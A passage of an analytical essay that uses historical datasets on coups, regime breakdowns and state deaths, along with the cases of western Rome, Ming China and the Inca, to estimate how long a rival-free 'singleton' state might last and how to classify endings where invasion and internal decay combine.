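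CrisisDB is also not very clear on ageing. FJehn reports that crises were slightly more severe in the second half of a polity's life, but notes that this weak trend is hard to reconcile with a risk of ending that clearly rises with age. Older states may be less able to survive an ordinary crisis, even if their crises are not much worse. The data partly fit this explanation, since some polities lasted long after major crises and others ended after a minor one.

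The preprint by Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) describes the 168 crises as "suggested by historians". The team set out to avoid earlier studies' reliance on a few famous cases, such as the fall of Rome, and included some crises that never became serious, such as Britain's Chartist movement. But historians can only suggest crises they know about. The first 50 records include the French, Russian, Mexican and Chinese revolutions, and nine of the 50 concern China. Recent crises outnumber early ones in the collection, and a crisis in which little happened may have left no trace.

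The early cases are also the hardest to code. For the end of Tiwanaku, a state in the Andes, Seshat dates the crisis to between 1000 and 1150 and marks civil war as unknown. Archaeologists have found deliberate damage to parts of the capital but cannot tell whether it happened before or after the collapse. Civil war is marked as unknown in five of the 50 records, all from the Americas before European contact. Treating these five as peaceful would understate internal conflict in some of the few societies in the sample that had no contact with the empires of Europe and Asia.

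## Coups, succession crises and revolts in the records of rulers

Most of the endings in the CrisisDB sample were of dynasties or regimes. Lists of rulers use a smaller unit, the individual ruler, and record how each one lost power. Foreign powers caused very few of these losses. But most of the losses left the state intact, so they are better evidence of the danger to whoever governs a singleton than of the danger to the singleton itself.

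### How rulers lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) counted 316 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and votes by a ruling body. The cause is clear in 303 cases. Regime insiders removed 205 of these dictators (68%), popular uprisings removed 32 and foreign intervention removed 16 (5%). Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, and assassins killed 20.

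Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. This includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, which the Communist Party's Central Committee approved. The line between a coup and a vote by a ruling body is therefore not very sharp. Coups were still the most common cause of removal when Svolik excluded dictators who had lasted less than a year.

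The Archigos database includes democratic leaders and goes back further. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) lists 3,025 periods in office in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. Of these, 577 ended irregularly, meaning that someone broke the country's rules to remove the leader, usually through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Another state deposed the leader in a further 72 cases, or 11% of the 649 forced removals.

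This figure may be too low, because Archigos classes a coup by local forces as domestic even if a foreign government organised it. The overthrows of Mohammad Mossadegh in Iran in 1953 and Salvador Allende in Chile in 1973 both count as domestic. More detailed codes for the 501 forced removals after 1918 make it possible to correct for this. Foreign force removed 45 leaders, domestic groups with foreign support removed 21, and foreign actors were responsible for five cases in a residual category. The total is 71, or 14%. Some foreign support must have stayed secret, but the share would reach half only if about 180 of the other 430 removals had a hidden foreign backer.

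The table applies the subtraction argument to these figures, with Fazal's count of state deaths for comparison. The last column shows how much longer the average time to an ending would be if outside powers caused no endings.

| Endings counted | Due to outside powers | Share | Average wait without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictators' non-constitutional exits, 1946–2008 (Svolik) | 16 of 303 | 5% | 1.06 times as long |
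| Forced removals of leaders, 1875–2004 (Goemans and colleagues) | 72 of 649 | 11% | 1.1 times as long |
| Forced removals after 1918, including those with foreign support | 71 of 501 | 14% | 1.2 times as long |
| State deaths in Fazal's article | 35 of 50 | 70% | 3.3 times as long |

The first three rows suggest that a ruler would gain very little security from having no rivals. The gain could be somewhat larger, because foreign wars also cause domestic removals. Napoleon III lost his throne to a republican uprising in Paris in September 1870, but only because the Prussians had captured him at Sedan two days earlier. Without rivals, he would not have been captured, and the uprising might not have happened. None of these datasets records how many coups and revolts followed a defeat abroad.

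Roman emperors were in more danger than most modern dictators. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* reanalyses data from Joseph Saleh, who found that 43 of the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, who died in 395, died violently. The 43 include suicides and deaths in battle against foreign enemies, but assassins alone killed almost 40% of the emperors. On average, an emperor died violently about once a decade for more than four centuries, and the empire survived each time. A longer list, which runs to the fall of Constantinople in 1453, includes 76 violent deaths among 175 emperors. Thus 33 of the 106 later emperors died violently, half the earlier proportion.

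Roman emperors were in most danger just after taking the throne, whereas states seem to be safest when they are new. The formula that *Power laws in the Roman Empire* fits to Saleh's data implies that an emperor's annual risk of violent death was about 27% after one year of rule and fell to about 2% after ten. At 13 years the risk jumps back to roughly 27%, perhaps because old enemies had regrouped or new ones had appeared. Relatively few emperors ruled for that long, so the jump is much less certain than the early decline.

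Some modern dictators also become safer with time. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them, from established autocrats, who have too much power for their allies to do so. Few rulers become established, because they must first get away with several power grabs, any of which may provoke a coup. Those who succeed usually lose power by some means other than a coup. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke.

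The ruler of a singleton who reached this position would have only death and uprisings without outside help to fear.

### The succession problem

A ruler's death is dangerous for a regime even when everyone expects it. Supporters stay loyal partly because they expect future rewards, and an ageing ruler with no heir cannot promise any beyond his lifetime. This gives them a reason to look for another patron, and each knows that the others are looking too. Naming an heir reassures them that the rewards will continue after the ruler's death.

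Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, hoping to bring down his regime. Because his vice-president, Hosni Mubarak, was already in place to succeed him and took over at once, the same group stayed in power under the same rules.

But a named heir is also the most obvious replacement for a ruler who is still alive. He has his own following, and he gains the most if the ruler loses power early. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali became prime minister of Tunisia in 1987, which made him next in line under the constitution. Within weeks, he had doctors declare the elderly president, Habib Bourguiba, unfit for office and took his place.

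A ruler who fears being overthrown by an heir can refuse to name one. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* describes how Guinea's first president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, did this. The constitution had no clear procedure for succession, which made him look irreplaceable, and for more than half of his time in office he had no prime minister or defence minister. No heir overthrew him, but about a week after he died in March 1984, army officers seized power and ended his party's rule. By contrast, Meng argues, a vice-presidency whose holder seldom changes marks out one person as the clear successor.

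A ruler who names a successor creates a possible rival, but leaving the succession open risks a fight after his death. Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, is one way to reduce both dangers. The heir's claim comes from his birth, so supporters know who will succeed and the ruler cannot easily choose someone else. The heir is also usually a generation younger, so he has time to wait for the throne.

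An invented example shows how much the heir's age matters. Everyone expects to live to 70, and the king is 55. A coup has a 50% chance of success, and a failed plotter dies. If the heir is the king's brother, aged 52, he can expect three years on the throne by waiting. Rebelling gives him a 50% chance of 18 years, or nine on average, so he does better to rebel. If the heir is the king's son, aged 30, he can expect 25 years by waiting. Rebelling gives him a 50% chance of 40 years, or 20 on average, so he does better to wait.

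The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested this reasoning on European monarchies between 1000 and 1800 and found that primogeniture lowered a monarch's risk of deposition. Stable kingdoms may also have found it easier to adopt and keep the rule, so primogeniture probably does not explain all of the difference in risk.

The Roman data point in the same direction. Emperors who inherited the throne lasted significantly longer than those who seized it, received it from the Senate or gained it in some other way. Modern figures show a similar gap, but many of the leaders who took power by the rules governed democracies, where coups are rare anyway. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, 158 of the 308 leaders who took power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also lost it irregularly (51%), compared with 213 of the 1,472 who took power by the rules (14%).

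*The rise predicts the fall* compares only non-democratic leaders and finds a different result. Those who came to power through a rebellion, a popular uprising or a coup that replaced the whole regime were substantially less likely to lose power by force than those who came to power by normal succession. Unlike heirs, they had already shown potential rivals how strong their coalition was. Leaders who had only ousted a colleague at the top were as likely as heirs to lose power by force. These findings would fit the Roman evidence if most usurpers replaced the emperor and kept the rest of the system.

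The founders of a singleton would probably resemble the victorious rebels, since they would have beaten or absorbed every competitor. Their successors would not have that advantage. Syria under the Assad family shows how much work a succession can take. Hafez al-Assad prepared his eldest son Basil for the presidency, and when Basil died in a car accident in 1994, he called back his younger son Bashar, an eye doctor in London. He spent his last years removing possible challengers and securing support for Bashar among old comrades, businessmen and party officials. Bashar took office in 2000 and ruled until rebels captured Damascus in December 2024.

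A machine would not have to age, so a singleton governed by one could avoid this danger as long as nobody replaced the machine.

### When the regime falls with its ruler

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records whether the regime survived each time a dictator lost power. It covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Sadat's regime survived his death, for example, but Sékou Touré's collapsed within days of his. About 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and in more than half of those cases another autocracy followed.

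When a coup replaces one general with another from the same inner circle, Geddes and colleagues record a new leader. They may record a new regime if the officers who take over come from a different ethnic group and bring their own people into government. Idi Amin's 1971 coup against President Milton Obote in Uganda counts as a change of regime because it put a different ethnic group and the army in control.

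Most types of dictatorship usually end by force. Geddes and colleagues found that coercion brought down more than 80% of personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments, and more than 60% of dominant-party regimes. Military regimes were more likely to leave power by negotiation. The study counts foreign invasions as coercion, along with coups, uprisings and insurgencies, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with Svolik's.

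*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) lists more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries, colonies and other territories from 1789 to 2016. The two most common endings were coups and changes made by the people in power themselves. The second kind includes an autocracy that introduces free elections and an elected president who abolishes them. For a guardian, the second kind may be more worrying, because it could happen without anyone defeating the guardian, if the guardian or the people in charge of it changed the rules it works by.

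Djuve and colleagues also found that regimes were more likely to end in poor countries and in those with slow or negative growth, and that poverty was strongly related to regimes ending by uprising. A prosperous singleton might therefore be safer than most of the regimes in these lists, for reasons unrelated to its lack of rivals.

The recorded length of a regime depends heavily on how much change a researcher allows before counting a new one. Geddes and colleagues count a single monarchy in Iran from 1925 until the revolution of 1979. Djuve and colleagues divide the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup against Mossadegh in 1953. Only they count the invasion as the end of a regime, though Iran remained the same state throughout.

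The choice of unit makes an even bigger difference. In the data that Geddes and colleagues compare, a dictator lasts about seven years on average before someone removes him, and a regime lasts about twice as long. The median unbroken period of autocracy, which may include several regimes, is 28 years by one common measure. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) uses yearly democracy scores from 1800 to 2018 to simulate how political systems change. In the simulation, half of all full autocracies had become democracies after 69 years, and half of all full democracies had become autocracies after 244 years. These periods are so long partly because the scores don't record one dictatorship replacing another.

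Monarchies are the most durable dictatorships in the post-war data. About 2% of them ended each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes. A settled line of succession may be one reason. But only the hardier monarchies had survived to 1946, and there were never many of them, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if other dictatorships adopted hereditary rule.

A leader is also in more danger when his regime ends than when he is replaced within it, though foreign countries often reduce that danger by taking him in. Goemans and colleagues recorded what happened to 567 leaders after an irregular removal. Within a year, 43% had gone into exile, 18% were in prison, 20% were dead and 19% had escaped punishment. Geddes and colleagues suggest that an outsider trying to persuade a personalist dictator to leave would probably have to offer him a safe place to go.

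Under a singleton, neither a deposed ruler nor a failed plotter could flee abroad. Rulers would therefore have more reason to fight to the end, and plotters would have more reason to hesitate. Coups might become rarer but bloodier, and the effect on how long the regime lasted would be uncertain.

### How often the state ended too

Haiti lost eight presidents between December 1908 and July 1915. Four went into exile, one died in an explosion, one went to prison and one was executed. A mob dragged the last of them out of the French legation and killed him. Haiti remained independent through the first seven changes, but after the eighth, American marines landed and the United States occupied the country until 1934. This period appears as eight internal removals in a list of rulers, but as one loss of independence, to an outside power, in a register of states. Both records are accurate, but the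 internal and external causes were not independent, because the United States used the disorder to justify the occupation.

Seshat also covers about 3,450 transfers of power in 261 polities. For each transfer, it records whether somebody overthrew the previous ruler and whether the transfer involved a struggle within the elite, a military revolt, a popular uprising, a separatist rebellion, a foreign invasion, other foreign interference or the assassination of the predecessor. One transfer can have several of these labels, so the shares of the different causes would add up to more than 100%. For example, the fall of the Abbasid caliph al-Muhtadi in 870 counts as an elite struggle, a military revolt and an assassination.

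The website displays eight transfers at a time. Ten of the 16 displayed on two dates were uncontested, including a change of British governor-general in India and Franklin Roosevelt succeeding Herbert Hoover. The other six were overturns. Four involved an elite struggle, two involved a military revolt and one involved a foreign invasion. Sixteen cases are far too few to estimate shares for the whole collection, but they are consistent with the modern data.

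All six states survived the overturn, but the Ostrogothic kingdom of Italy was gone within 20 years. Theodahad had his cousin and co-ruler Amalasuintha killed in 535, and the emperor Justinian used the murder as a reason to invade. The whole collection covers 261 polities, and each ends only once, so at most 261 of the 3,450 transfers of power, or 8%, can have coincided with the end of a polity. The true figure is lower, because Seshat splits many states into periods and counts each period as a separate polity.

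Djuve and colleagues list 1,900 regimes, of which at most 197 were still in place in 2016, so at least 1,700 had ended. Fazal's article, which covers much of the same period, lists 15 non-violent state deaths. If each of those 15 also ended a regime, fewer than 1% of regime endings also ended the state without outside force. However, Djuve and colleagues count many fairly small changes as regime endings. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, they list 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues list 487. At that ratio, about 900 regimes would have ended by the stricter standard, and the 15 state deaths would be about one in 60 of those endings.

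If a regime lasts 14 years on average and one in 60 regime endings also ends the state, a state that nobody could conquer would last, very roughly, 840 years. The true figure could be higher, because democracies outlast dictatorships and some of the 15 deaths were mergers, which need a second state. It could also be lower, because Fazal's list leaves out collapses such as Somalia's.

Even so, the gap between 14 years and 840 is large enough to show that counts of coups and succession fights greatly overstate the internal danger to a state, while registers of states greatly understate the danger to the people and rules that govern it.

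States also differ widely around the average of one in 60. Geddes and colleagues recorded what came after each autocracy, and the categories that QoG, a data service at the University of Gothenburg, lists for their data include foreign occupation, loss of independence and rule by warlords. Of the 16 countries that were communist in 1988, 11 saw the old regime fall within a few years, and five of those 11 ceased to exist as states. East Germany and South Yemen each merged with a neighbour, and the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up.

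Three break-ups among 11 fallen regimes is a rate of 27%, about 16 times the average. At that rate, a state would last only about 50 years if its regimes lasted the same 14 years each. The communist countries are an extreme case, since their regimes fell in a single wave and influenced one another. But the three that broke up were all federations of several nations, each held together by a single ruling party. A singleton would have to govern every nation in the world, so it may have more in common with those federations than with Haiti, where president after president fell and nobody tried to divide the country.

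## Invasion after internal decay: Rome, Ming China and the Inca

The hardest state deaths to classify by cause are those in which a foreign army attacked a state already in a civil war. Historians often distinguish the proximate cause, the event that ended the state, from the underlying causes, the conditions that made that event possible. An invasion can be the proximate cause when the underlying cause is a civil war, but rebels can also overthrow a government that a foreign war has already bankrupted.

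The subtraction argument depends on what would have happened if the invader had never come. Nobody can observe that, but the histories of western Rome, Ming China and the Inca Empire give some basis for a guess.

### Western Rome

In 376 many Goths fleeing the Huns crossed the Danube into the Roman Empire. Two years later they killed the emperor Valens in battle. At the end of 406 Vandals, Alans and Sueves crossed the Rhine. The Roman army in Britain then backed its own emperor, Constantine III, who took over Gaul and Spain, so the western government had to fight a usurper and the invaders at the same time. In 408 the emperor Honorius had his best general, Stilicho, executed. Roman troops massacred the families of barbarian soldiers serving in Italy, and thousands of those soldiers defected to the Gothic leader Alaric, who sacked Rome in 410.

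Losing North Africa cost the government the most, because the region sent Italy grain and tax money and needed few troops to defend it. The Vandals crossed over from Spain in 429, shortly after a war between the Roman commander in Africa and the court in Italy, and took Carthage in 439. The government could then pay fewer soldiers, so it lost more provinces. Expeditions to recover Africa failed in 460 and 468. In 476 the army of Italy mutinied over land, and one of its officers, Odoacer, deposed the emperor Romulus Augustulus. The last emperor to rule from Italy therefore fell to his own soldiers, although most of them came from peoples beyond the frontier.

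Edward Gibbon, whose *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* appeared between 1776 and 1788, called Rome's decline "the natural and inevitable effect of immoderate greatness". He blamed armies that had learned to install and depose emperors, and to some extent Christianity, and he was more surprised that the empire had lasted so long than that it fell. His view has difficulty explaining the eastern half of the empire, which had the same religion and much the same laws and army but survived until 1453.

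In *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), Peter Heather argues that the western empire fell mainly because of outside pressure. In his account, the fourth-century West was in reasonable health, the Huns drove unusually large groups across the frontier, and nothing suggests the western empire would have ended in the fifth century without them. He supports this with tax and army records. In 445, for example, the government cut the taxes of two damaged African provinces to an eighth of the normal amount. But Heather also thinks Rome helped create its enemies, because centuries of Roman attacks, subsidies and trade had encouraged small tribes to combine into larger ones.

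In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins agrees that the invasions were violent and decisive, and uses finds of pottery, roof tiles and coins to show how far living standards fell. He gives more weight to luck and to how invasion and civil war made each other worse. He attributes the East's survival partly to geography, because the straits at Constantinople kept invaders in the Balkans from reaching its richest provinces.

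Walter Goffart disagrees with both about how much conquest there was. In *Barbarians and Romans* (1980), he argues that Roman governments settled many of the newcomers by agreement and gave them a share of tax revenue. He calls the fall of the West "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". His account fits the Goths, whom the government settled in Aquitaine in 418, much better than the Vandals, who took the richest part of Africa by force. If Goffart is even partly right, some of the "conquerors" were allies whom the government had invited in and could no longer control.

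Alexander Demandt collected 210 explanations for the fall of Rome in *Der Fall Roms* (1984), including lead poisoning, gout and Bolshevisation. Bennett (2022) mentions this catalogue in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* and divides explanations for the fall of states into internal and external ones. He says each kind seems to explain part of the story or some of the cases.

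Without the invaders, the West would probably have kept having civil wars. Such wars had helped divide the empire in the third century. From 260 to 274 a breakaway empire held Gaul and Britain, and the rulers of Palmyra in Syria took over much of the East, until the emperor Aurelian reconquered both. The West might have split permanently into several Roman states, or another strong emperor might have reunited it. The third-century split is an imperfect precedent, though, because foreign invasions had also helped cause it.

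Without the civil wars, the West would probably have survived the fifth century, perhaps with the loss of some border provinces. It had recovered from civil war and invasion before. In the early 350s a civil war drew troops away from the Rhine and Germanic armies overran the frontier, but Julian, a future emperor, restored it within about five years. The invaders after 406 were more numerous and could soon live off provinces they had taken from Rome. Heather is probably right that the West would have lasted longer without these invaders, but they would not have got as far as they did if the Romans had been united.

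### Ming China

By the 1630s the Ming government was fighting two wars. In the north-east the Manchus, who had attacked in 1618, were taking over the lands beyond the Great Wall, and in 1636 their ruler proclaimed a new dynasty, the Qing. In the north-west, drought and famine had helped start a series of rebellions. The government raised the land tax several times to pay for the Manchu war, which helped the rebels recruit.

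In 1638 imperial troops nearly destroyed the army of the rebel leader Li Zicheng. That winter the Manchus raided the country around Beijing, and the court moved two of its best commanders east to meet them. Li rebuilt his army, and in April 1644 he captured Beijing. The Chongzhen emperor killed himself. The main Manchu army was still outside the Wall, but Wu Sangui, the Ming general guarding the pass at its eastern end, joined forces with the Manchus against Li. The Manchus entered Beijing about six weeks after Li had captured it.

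Gao, Ludlow and colleagues (2021), in *Volcanic climate impacts can act as ultimate and proximate causes*, compared the dates that 56 authorities give for the ends of Chinese dynasties. Most date the end of the Ming to 1644, but some choose 1662, when Wu Sangui, by then serving the Qing, captured and executed the last serious Ming claimant in the south. The choice of date largely determines whether the dynasty's end is attributed to revolt or conquest, because Chinese rebels overthrew it in its capital in April 1644 and the foreign Qing completed their conquest of the country in 1662.

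If the Manchus had not invaded in 1644, the Ming would still have lost Beijing and probably the whole of the north. Li had already proclaimed his own dynasty, and he had a good precedent, because the Ming itself had grown out of a rebellion against the Yuan. The mandate of heaven, the belief that heaven withdraws its approval from rulers who fail their people, also made a new ruling house easier to accept. Gao and colleagues suggest that this belief helps explain why fighting usually died down quickly after a dynasty fell. So without the Manchu invasion, the same state would probably have continued under a new regime, or split between a northern dynasty and what was left of the Ming.

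If the Manchus had disappeared in 1618 rather than when the dynasty collapsed, the Ming would have had lower taxes and no war in the north-east, and would have been free to fight Li in 1638. The dynasty might well have lasted decades longer. Removing a rival that late leaves the damage it has already done. A singleton would have had no rival since its founding, so the earlier date is the better comparison.

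Without the famine and rebellions, the Ming would probably have kept the Manchus beyond the Wall. The Manchus had raided northern China several times in 26 years of war, but they kept no territory there until a Ming general let them in. Chinese soldiers who had changed sides made up much of the army that later conquered the south.

### The Inca

The Inca emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, and so did the son he had probably chosen to succeed him. Many historians blame smallpox, which the Spanish had brought to the Americas, but others doubt that the disease was smallpox or that smallpox had reached the Andes before the Spanish did. Two other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, fought a war over the throne. In 1532 Atahualpa's generals captured Huáscar and took the capital, Cuzco.

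That November, Francisco Pizarro arrived with 168 men at Cajamarca, where Atahualpa was staying. The Spanish seized him in a surprise attack, and his army, which was many times larger, did little without his orders. The Spanish executed him in 1533 and marched on Cuzco with the help of Huáscar's supporters and of subject peoples who resented Inca rule. A large uprising in 1536 failed to drive them out. A smaller Inca state lasted in the forests of Vilcabamba until 1572.

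If Pizarro had never landed, Atahualpa would probably have ruled a reunited empire, because he had already won the succession war. The war would have counted as another violent change of ruler, like most of those in the lists of dictators and emperors. If no Europeans had reached the Americas, the epidemic might not have happened, and the war would have been less likely. A dispute over the succession was always possible, though, because the Inca had no firm rule like primogeniture.

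If the Inca had been united, Pizarro's small force would probably have failed, but other Spaniards would have followed, so unity would more likely have delayed the conquest than prevented it. The Spanish had steel weapons, horses and ships, and Old World diseases would have kept killing people in the Andes. Hernán Cortés had already conquered the Aztec Empire in 1521, when it was not in a succession war, although he did depend on the Aztecs' many local enemies.

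Disease and conquest coincided elsewhere in the Americas too. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences* estimates that the Illinois Confederation's population fell from about 12,000 in 1680 to 1,900 in 1763 and about 300 in 1778. It records an epidemic, a civil war and a conquest. If invaders bring the disease that weakens a state, much of its "internal" decay is part of the outside threat.

The table shows what would probably have happened in each case. The "decay" column gives the outcome without Rome's civil wars, the famine and rebellions in China, or the epidemic and succession war in the Andes.

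| | Without the invader | Without the decay |
|---|---|---|
| Western Rome | More civil wars, and perhaps a lasting split into several Roman states | Survival through the fifth century, with some border provinces lost |
| Ming China | A new Chinese dynasty, at least in the north | The Manchus kept beyond the Great Wall |
| Inca Empire | Atahualpa as ruler of a reunited empire | A later and more costly Spanish conquest |

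The Inca Empire is therefore the strongest case for attributing a state's death to a rival, and the Ming dynasty is the weakest. Removing either invasion or internal decay would probably have saved the western Roman Empire for some time.

### Old dynasties and young rivals

Three famous cases cannot show how often invasion and decay go together. China has the best records for a larger comparison because its historians documented dynasties, wars and disasters for more than two thousand years.

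The economist Qiang Chen (2015), in *Climate shocks, dynastic cycles and nomadic conquests*, studied why nomads sometimes conquered the far more numerous Chinese from 221 BCE onward. His summary for a general audience, published by Oxford University Press under the same title, counts at least eight such conquests. He found that conquest was more likely when the Chinese dynasty was much older than the nomadic regime facing it. He argues that a dynasty is usually strongest under its founder and soon after, and that corruption and vested interests then weaken it.

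The Northern Song, founded in 960, shows how the measure works. Of its three main northern neighbours, the Liao was about 45 years older than the Song, Western Xia was about 80 years younger, and the Jin, founded in 1115, was 155 years younger. The Jin, the youngest of the three, conquered northern China in 1127. The gap between the Ming and the Qing was even larger, at about 270 years counting from the Qing's proclamation in 1636.

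The result held up in several checks. An earlier version of the paper, *Climate Shocks, Dynastic Cycles, and Nomadic Conquests* (Chen 2012), also used the latitude of the border between the Chinese and the nomads as the outcome, and found the age effect again when it extended the analysis to world history. This is evidence for the kind of frailty that Scheffer and colleagues proposed. Many of the dynasties that the nomads conquered would have been good candidates for a rebellion if there had been no nomads.

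But the gap in age can be large either because the Chinese dynasty was old or because the nomadic regime was new, and new nomadic regimes were often dangerous. They had recently united several tribes under a successful war leader, and that unity might not outlive him. The Jin, for example, destroyed the Liao in 1125, two years before taking northern China from the Song. If the strength of new rivals explains most of the effect, the internal condition of the Chinese dynasty mattered less than Chen thinks, and removing the rivals would have helped more. With only about eight conquests, it would be hard to tell the two explanations apart.

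Drought links the causes more directly. Chen found that conquest was more likely in dry periods, and Bai and Kung (2011), in *Climate shocks and sino-Nomadic conflict*, found that nomads also raided more when there was less rain. Nomads who lost pasture had a stronger reason to attack. The evidence on cold is less consistent. According to *Climate change, state capacity and nomad–agriculturalist conflicts in Chinese history*, nomads were more likely to break through Chinese defences when drought and cooling came together, but in Chen's earlier version the effects of snow, frost and unusual temperatures were not robust.

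A drought that sent nomads south could also ruin Chinese harvests, reduce tax income and start rebellions. Some conquests therefore happened in years when the internal danger was also high. A state without rivals would still have faced these droughts.

### Volcanoes and the fall of dynasties

Large volcanic eruptions are useful for studying the causes of dynastic collapse because no ruler or rebel can trigger an eruption. They put sulphur into the upper atmosphere, which can cool summers and weaken the monsoon for a year or more. Gao and colleagues used sulphate in polar ice to date 156 eruptions and compared those dates with the end dates of 68 Chinese and neighbouring dynasties between 1 and 1911 CE.

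Of the 68 collapses, 62 had at least one eruption between ten years before and two years after. But eruptions were common, with 156 in about 1,900 years. A random 13-year period would contain at least one about 65% of the time, so about 44 of the 68 collapses would have had an eruption nearby by chance. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Gao and colleagues moved the collapses to random dates 10,000 times. They found as many eruptions near the random dates as near the real ones only about once in 2,000 tries.

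The true odds are probably less extreme. Some collapses came close together, such as those of Min in 945 and the Later Jin in 946, so a single eruption can count towards both. Scattering the dates at random breaks up these groups and makes the real pattern look more unusual than it is. Several of the largest eruptions were also not followed by a quick collapse. The Ming lasted 44 years after Huaynaputina erupted in 1600, and the Qing lasted almost a century after Tambora erupted in 1815.

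Gao and colleagues looked at the 25 collapses after 850, for which they had yearly counts of wars. Dynasties that fell after few or small eruptions had usually been through a lot of fighting first, while those that fell after heavy volcanic activity had seen less. The rank correlation between volcanic sulphate and warfare was −0.41, where −1 would mean that collapses with more sulphate always had less war. In years without a collapse, it was close to zero. The Yuan dynasty fell in 1368 after more warfare than any of the others and with no eruption around that time. The Ming is an exception, as it had both a great deal of war and two eruptions, in 1637 and 1641.

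In their terms, a small eruption that brings down a dynasty already under strain is an "ultimate" cause, and a large one that can do so with little prior strain is a "proximate" cause. Many historians would instead call the years of war the underlying cause and the small eruption the trigger. This difference does no harm if readers know which events happened, but a database that stores only the label "ultimate cause" would be very hard to interpret.

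The study also does not separate invasion from internal breakdown. It counts rebellions as well as wars between kingdoms, so a dynasty "under strain" might have been facing either. *States and Wars* (Chen and Ma, 2022) divides Chinese warfare into wars between farming states and nomads, wars among farming states, and internal rebellions. Repeating the volcanic study with these categories would show whether an eruption was more dangerous for a dynasty facing rebels or one with a strong neighbour.

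### Why the shares need not add up

When two causes work together, the question of how much of the danger was "due to" each of them may have no single answer. The following hazards are invented:

| | No strong rival | Strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| **No internal decay** | 0.1% a year | 0.5% a year |
| **Internal decay** | 0.4% a year | 2.0% a year |

A decayed state with a strong rival has a hazard of 2.0% a year and a mean life of 50 years. Removing the rival lowers the hazard to 0.4%, a fall of 80%. Removing the decay instead lowers it to 0.5%, a fall of 75%. It is therefore correct to say both that rivals cause 80% of the danger and that decay causes 75%. The two shares add up to 155% because most of the danger arises only when both causes are present, so removing either one eliminates that part.

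The 2.0% consists of a background hazard of 0.1 percentage points, 0.3 points from decay alone, 0.4 from a rival alone, and 1.2 that arise only when decay and a rival occur together. That joint effect is 60% of the total. The rival's share is 80% if all of the joint effect is assigned to it, 50% if the effect is split equally, and 20% if all of it is assigned to decay. No further evidence about the state could show which share is right, because they differ only in how they divide the joint effect.

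The 80% is the relevant number for a singleton because it compares the same state with and without a rival. The 20% would be right only for a state that had already eliminated its decay. Such a state's total hazard would already have fallen to 0.5%, and removing the rival would lower it to 0.1%, a mean life of 1,000 years.

Data can help estimate the size of the joint effect. If the effects of a rival and decay were additive, the hazard with both would have been 0.8%. Removing the rival would then cut it by 50%, and removing the decay by 38%. These shares and the 12% from the background hazard would add up to 100%.

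The two versions would produce different patterns among states that ended. Suppose that half of all states have a strong rival, whether or not they are in decay. If the hazard with both decay and a strong rival is 2.0%, strong rivals are present in 83% of the endings of decayed and sound states alike. If the effects only add up, so that the hazard with both is 0.8%, the figure drops to 67% for decayed states but stays at 83% for sound ones. In that case, among states that ended, those with one problem are less likely to have had the other.

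Gao and colleagues found roughly this pattern for eruptions and war. Their negative correlation suggests that the two worked partly as alternatives and that their joint effect was smaller than in the invented table. Whether the same is true of rivals and decay is unknown. The sample is only 25 collapses, and an eruption is a very different danger from a Manchu army.

The table also assumes that rivals and decay are independent, and the three histories give good reason to doubt this. The Manchu war led to the taxes that helped the rebels, and Europeans may have brought the epidemic that killed Huayna Capac. Suppose half of all decayed states with a strong rival would not have decayed without it. Without the rival, half of these states would have a hazard of 0.4% and half would have 0.1%, an average of 0.25%. The rival's share would then be about 88%. But a rival can also push a state into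 reforms that prevent decay, which would put its share below 80%.

### How to code a mixed ending

Historians have not agreed on what would have happened, so most databases use simpler rules. The next table applies four possible rules to the three cases. The answers under the last two rules depend on the guesses made above.

| An ending counts as a conquest if ... | Western Rome | Ming China | Inca Empire | Conquests |
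|---|---|---|---|---|
| an outside army overthrew the last ruler in the capital | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| outsiders ruled most of the territory afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| the state or dynasty would have lasted if the invader had stayed away at the end | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| the invader would have won even without the decay | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Three cases are far too few for an estimate, but they show how much the result depends on the rule for classifying state deaths. Removing conquest would make the mean life 1.5 times as long under one rule and three times as long under another. Under the rule that counts all three deaths as conquests, no hazard would be left, and the subtraction argument would imply that Rome, the Ming and the Inca could have lasted forever. The history of Roman usurpers and Chinese rebellions makes that implausible.

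Registers of states come closest to classifying a state's death by who ruled afterwards, which favours conquest because it ignores everything that happened before the invaders took over. Lists of rulers come closest to classifying it by who removed the last ruler, which favours internal breakdown. This difference may explain part of the gap between Fazal's 70% and the 5% to 14% in the lists of rulers.

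Seshat marks every cause that was present, which avoids having to choose one, but the overlapping shares cannot be used directly in the subtraction argument. If a database marked conquest in 80% of endings and civil war in 75%, as it might for the decayed states in the invented example, it would not follow that removing rivals leaves only 20% of the danger. Some of those conquests might be like that of the Ming, where a rebel army had already taken the capital.

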